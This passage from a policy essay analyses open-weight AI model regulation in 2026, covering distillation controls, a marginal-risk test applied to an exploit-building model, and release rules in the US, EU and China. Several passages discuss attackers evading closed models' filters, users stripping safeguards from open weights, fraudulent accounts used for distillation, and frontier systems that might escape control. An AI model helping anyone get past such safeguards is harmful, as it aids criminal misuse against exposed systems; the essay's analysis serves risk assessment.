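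Distillation is the hardest of these to control through price. Distilling R1 takes 4 billion tokens, which would cost $100,000 from a closed model at an assumed $25 per million. Even if a control raised that cost tenfold, the distiller would pay $1 million, a tiny part of what a frontier model costs to develop. A policy against distillation therefore depends on the developer checking identities and watching for unusual patterns of use, so that it can find the customers who are distilling and cut them off. Such a policy could lengthen the lag for every capability the student model would have learned, whereas a limit on chips affects only what the follower has to compute for itself.

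American officials have accused Chinese companies of distilling US models on a large scale, and some have proposed retaliating against the companies' open models. Tech Policy Press describes an industry campaign against export controls and other restrictions on those models. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) described the administration as certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can't receive specified American goods without a licence. Listing a company would make its next model harder to train, but people could still use the models it had already published.

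Uren also reports that Beijing was considering its own limits on exports of Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open models, so such a limit could slow the spread of new capabilities more than any American rule on chips. But it would have this effect only if China's government stopped developers from publishing the weights at all, because a model that people can download in China will soon spread abroad.

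## What open-weight policy tracks

A developer who publishes a model's weights removes the cost of training for everyone who uses the model afterwards. In the earlier example, 45 actors could afford to train a dangerous capability in year two, and 1,215 could afford it by year five. If one of the 45 published its model in year two, all 1,215 would have the capability at once, and the chance of at least one misuse would rise from 4.4% to 70%. The increase could be larger, because many people who could never spend $400,000 on training can rent a few chips to run the model.

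The largest systems change much less, because the company with the most chips loses only its exclusive access to that one model.

Publishing a model's weights also ends the developer's control over how people use it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) summarises Amodei's argument that the developer can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. The think tank CNAS (2024) points out that the developer can't watch for dangerous uses either, because the model runs on other people's hardware. Users can remove the safeguards with very little effort, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*.

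Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, so publishing a dangerous model is a much more serious mistake than delaying a harmless one. If a developer holds back a harmless model, its users might get it three months late. A dangerous model that has been published stays in circulation until defences make it harmless, and in the meantime people may find better ways to misuse it. If the model is hosted, the developer can respond to such a discovery by changing the filters.

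Many supporters of open weights want the developer to lose control of the model. According to Noqta, the security researcher Niels Provos argued in June that no political order can take an open model away from its users, and he cited the overnight loss of Claude Fable 5 as a warning. In an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories say open weights encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on.

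Open models can help defenders too. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, whereas a small local model could check each one for phishing messages and signs of a break-in. The US military's research agency DARPA released the defensive systems from its AI hacking competition as open source, partly for this reason.

### What one more open model adds

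Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step test of marginal risk. The same year, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, took a similar approach in a report on open-weight models. It advised the government to monitor them and collect evidence, but not to restrict them yet. In the report's chapter *Geopolitical Considerations*, NTIA warns that other countries could use American models to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services, but expects open releases to help relations with allies and developing countries.

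GLM-5.3, which trailed the frontier by four to five months on hacking when it came out, is a good case for the six steps:

1. **Identify the threat.** A criminal wants to turn a published security fix into an attack on people who haven't installed it.
2. **Assess the risk without the new model.** Skilled people can already do this by hand, and others can try a closed model or an older open one.
3. **Assess the existing defences.** Browsers update themselves, but users are exposed until the update arrives.
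4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.
5. **Ask how easily people can defend against it.** A browser maker can deliver fixes faster, but a hospital with old equipment often can't.
6. **State the uncertainties.** Nobody knows how many criminals lacked a tool this good, or how many could already get past a closed model's filters.

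The second step heavily affects the result, because GLM-5.3 looks dangerous or harmless depending on what it is compared with. The table uses scores on ExploitBench, the exploit-building test described earlier. The score for a person without AI is an assumption.

| Comparison | Score without GLM-5.3 | Added by GLM-5.3, at 54% |
|---|---|---|
| An untrained person with no AI | Close to 0 | About 54 points |
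| Kimi K3, the best open model tested before it | 32% | 22 points |
| Leading US closed models with no safeguards in the way | 76% | Nothing |

The most useful comparison is with the best tool each attacker already has. Suppose a share *q* of attackers can get past the closed models' safeguards. They already have a tool that scores 76%, so the release gives them nothing. The others move from Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3. The average gain is therefore

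22 × (1 − *q*) points.

The release adds about 20 points if one attacker in ten can get past the safeguards, but about 2 if nine in ten can. These numbers only show how much the answer depends on *q*, because a test score isn't the chance of a successful crime.

The evidence on *q* is mixed. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, so false accounts are not hard to get. But most of a distiller's requests look ordinary, while a request for a working browser attack has to pass a separate filter. Closed developers who say open models are dangerous are also assuming that their own safeguards work, because an open release adds little risk if those safeguards fail.

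How much an open-weight model helps defenders also depends on which other models they can use. A security team with full access to a closed model gains little from GLM-5.3, but its predecessor was a great help to Hugging Face, whose investigators ran into closed models' filters in July.

Comparing each model only with the last one can miss a large total gain when releases come quickly. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in June, Kimi K3 added 8 points in July, and GLM-5.3 added 22 in August. A rule that blocked any release adding more than 25 points would have allowed the last two, although together they added 30 points in about two months. A regulator can avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do at the start of the year or what essential systems can currently withstand.

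### The rules on release in late 2026

The US government's main tool is the voluntary review that President Trump set up by executive order on 2 June. Developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before a wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) connects the order to reports that frontier models can find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. The order requires no licence or permit. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

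Open-weight models from American companies are reportedly exempt from US frontier model review. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) adds that the White House has no plans to publish the review framework, so outsiders can't check its terms.

The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. A developer can still fix a problem that the government finds in a hosted model a week after launch, but problems in an open model have to be found and fixed before release. The exemption has little practical effect for now, because the review is voluntary and the strongest open models are Chinese. It would matter much more if an American company released an open model at the frontier.

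The EU's AI Act partially exempts developers of open models. To qualify, a developer must use a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model, and must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. The developer then doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but still has to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

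The exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk, so an open developer above the Act's compute threshold has the same duties as a closed one. The exemption therefore depends on training compute, and a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp can fall below the threshold. The Commission can order a developer above the threshold to withdraw a model, but the order can't remove the copies on people's own machines.

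China came closer to restricting releases. In July, regulators consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. RANE (2026) reports that officials also discussed making the theft or leak of Chinese model technology an offence under the national security law.

The draft rules of 16 October are much milder towards open models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) describes the rules based on a post by an account tied to China's state broadcaster. A large model falls under the controls if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. But open-source technology gets an automatic licence ("immediate reporting and export" in the post). DeepSeek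 and MiniMax have already registered and received the right to publish and license their models abroad.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Govrin, *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*), so a successor of the same size would exceed the draft's size limit. Moonshot could still publish it after notifying the government. GLM-5.3's base has 700 billion parameters, far below the limit, but a model like it could still come under the controls because of its training compute, ranking or data. The draft would restrict models of any size trained on what China classes as "important data", and ban exports of large models trained on "core data". AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, with final rules to follow after public comments closed on 15 November.

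### Licensing and free speech

According to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), some AI safety experts expect governments to ban open-weight models soon. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what such a ban would look like and whether a government could carry it out.

The usual US policy tools are poorly suited to restricting foreign open-weight models. Stout points out that putting a foreign developer on the Entity List doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models. The president's emergency economic powers exempt "informational materials", and courts used that exemption in 2020 to block parts of the restrictions on TikTok. Rules for companies that host models or sell services built on them would be easier for a government to defend in court.

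Requiring a licence to publish weights could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The main precedent comes from the dispute over encryption. According to an essay in Lawfare, the State Department refused to give the mathematician Daniel Bernstein the permission he needed to share an encryption program he had written. He sued, and a district court held that the program's source code was speech. Model weights differ from source code, which people write and read, because nobody can read a trillion parameters. Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models deserve strong protection anyway, because they are models of human expression.

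In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to settle this. These protections might resemble those in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film. A similar rule for weights would put the burden on the regulator to show that a model was dangerous, and would prevent the regulator from blocking a release by never deciding.

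### Amodei's position

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that didn't sign a letter defending open weights. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed it after Kimi K3 came close to matching American models at a fraction of the cost. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

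Amodei instead supports three measures, according to The Next Web (2026): keeping powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He sees little use in an American ban on Chinese models. "Bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses," he writes, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, so the ban would mainly protect American companies from competition.

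His main disagreement with the letter is about defence. In his statement for Anthropic, he says broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon with ordinary materials, while even a very fast defence would take years. He wants each model tested before release to find out which side it would help more.

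Critics, including Sacks, fear regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. Amodei's proposal avoids the most obvious version of this because Anthropic's models would face the same tests, but the tests would be harder on open developers. A closed developer whose model has a dangerous ability can pass by showing that its filters work, while an open developer would have to take the ability out of the model because users can remove the filters. The heavier burden reflects a real difference in risk, but it also gives Anthropic a commercial advantage, which is a good reason to have somebody else design and run the tests.

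### More American open models

Other proposals would increase the number of open models while trying to make them safer. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading laboratories the antitrust safe harbour they want, which would let them cooperate on security threats without being sued for collusion. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version passed an independent risk evaluation.

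The marginal risk would depend largely on how long companies waited to publish each model. If American companies published a year after the closed release, while Chinese open models trailed the closed models by four to seven months, the American models would add competition but give attackers very little new ability. If they published after three months, the model would often be the best open model in the world, and evaluators would have to catch any danger before its release. The companies have reason to resist either schedule because they fear that publishing even older models would make distillation easier.

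Hedlin wants the government to pay for open models directly. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose models met performance and safety standards, and pay only on delivery. Agencies that need customised models would favour secure American open ones, and closed laboratories could sell open developers the right to distill their models. The United States has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, and Hedlin hopes that its researchers will develop ways to remove dangerous abilities from models and to build safeguards that users can't strip out. The United States could then share those methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

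The plan is weak against misuse because attackers can choose which model to use. A safer American model could replace a Chinese one in thousands of companies without affecting a criminal who still prefers the Chinese one. The plan reduces misuse only if Chinese developers adopt the safeguards too. It would do more to prevent accidents, because most people who run agents carelessly have no reason to look for an unsafe model.

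Sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it depends on, is another reason to want open models. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes it as now a priority for many governments. A country that has downloaded a model keeps it whatever the US or Chinese government decides later, but the country may still need the next version. Sharma compares China's free models to Huawei's telecoms business, in which the company gains influence by selling everything around the product. The Centre for Future Generations warns that Europe could exchange one dependency for another.

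That dependency became more visible in October. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* considers what China's draft controls could mean for AI sovereignty. Even with automatic licences for open models, the registration system gives Beijing a way to stop future releases. If it did so, a country that had built its public services on Chinese models would stop receiving updates.

### Do open models slow the frontier?

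Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". According to Stout, Ball argues that companies will invest less in frontier models if free substitutes soon follow. Stout replies that free software often moves profits elsewhere without destroying them. Linux, which does much of what Windows does, became the basis for Android and much of the cloud-computing business. Stout also sees a contradiction in saying both that the frontier is very valuable and that cheaper models will make it not worth investing in.

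Both effects are possible, and the lag helps determine which is larger. Suppose a frontier model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month after running costs, so the developer recovers its investment in six months. If a free model matches it after four months and all of its customers switch, the developer loses $1 billion. If the developer instead keeps half of its monthly profit, it breaks even eight months after launch and makes money after that.

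The leaders' behaviour so far fits the second case better. For years, open models have trailed them by only a few months, yet OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Spending might have grown even faster without open competitors, so Ball could be right about the direction of the effect even if it is small.

Ball means this as a criticism of open weights, but people who fear the largest systems most could see it as an argument for them. If open releases make frontier training less profitable, they slow the development of systems that might escape control or concentrate power, but they also spread older capabilities to criminals faster. To judge that trade-off, a government has to decide which danger it considers more serious.

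### Waiting until defences are ready

A release rule could combine the marginal-risk test with an adaptation buffer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on a careful risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A stricter version would let a developer publish a model with a dangerous ability only once defences against that ability were in place.

For hacking, an evaluator could use the candidate model to attack up-to-date copies of critical systems such as hospital networks and power-grid software. If the attacks failed and the operators had installed the same updates, the developer could publish the weights. Before then, the developer would give defenders access to the model, because the rule would otherwise keep a useful tool from the people it was meant to help.

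A rule like this tracks the danger of cheap copies more directly than any compute threshold because it applies regardless of a model's age or size. It also avoids the problem of small steps, since each release faces the same standard. Z.ai adopted a small, voluntary version when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, but organisations typically need four months to get and install a patch. Even the 30 days in the American review would cover only about a quarter of that time.

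The rule would need a deadline. By early November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software. If developers had to wait for every flaw to be patched, they might wait indefinitely, and a single slow organisation could block every release. With a deadline of, say, six months, defenders would know how long they had, and an American court would be more likely to accept the rule. However, some systems would still be vulnerable on the day of release.

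A deadline makes much less sense for engineered viruses, because no country could build new vaccine factories in six months. The developer would instead have to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model before publishing it, and the evaluator would have to check that users couldn't cheaply restore it. The rest of the model could still be open.

### When other countries publish anyway

Suppose a hacking ability appears at the frontier in month 0, and defenders need ten months to protect essential systems. If governments did not intervene, a Chinese developer would publish a model with the ability in month 5, an American one in month 7, and one from a third country in month 8. The dates are invented, but the order of the Chinese and American developers matches the present situation.

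| Countries that follow the rule | First open release | Time left unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 5 | 5 months |
| United States only | Month 5 | 5 months |
| United States and China | Month 8 | 2 months |
| All | Month 10 | None |

An American rule achieves nothing in this example, because the American developer was never going to be first. It would also drive users who want an open model to Chinese ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede American open models the greatest single potential threat to the country's lead in AI. That seems exaggerated while the leading American models are closed, but American developers would still lose users. The rule would be useful if an American company were about to publish a model well ahead of every Chinese open model.

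A joint rule would achieve the most, and China and the United States have some reason to want one. According to AsiaOne, China's commerce ministry said its October draft was partly meant to prevent the misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself. In September the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Hedlin argues that an agreement would be easier if both had frontier open models, because each would give up something comparable. Under an agreement made now, China would limit its most successful AI exports, while the United States would limit very little.

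Without an agreement, a government can still regulate the companies that host open models within its borders. Most people can't run the largest models at home, so hosts could check customers and refuse obvious attacks, much as closed developers do. This wouldn't cover criminals who use a foreign host or rent chips to run the model themselves, and it would become less effective as smaller models gained the same abilities.

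A government acting alone also gets the same advance warning from frontier models as everyone else. If a closed model shows a new hacking ability in January and open models trail by four to seven months, hospitals and power companies should expect attackers to get a free model with that ability between May and August, whatever their own country's rules on releasing models.
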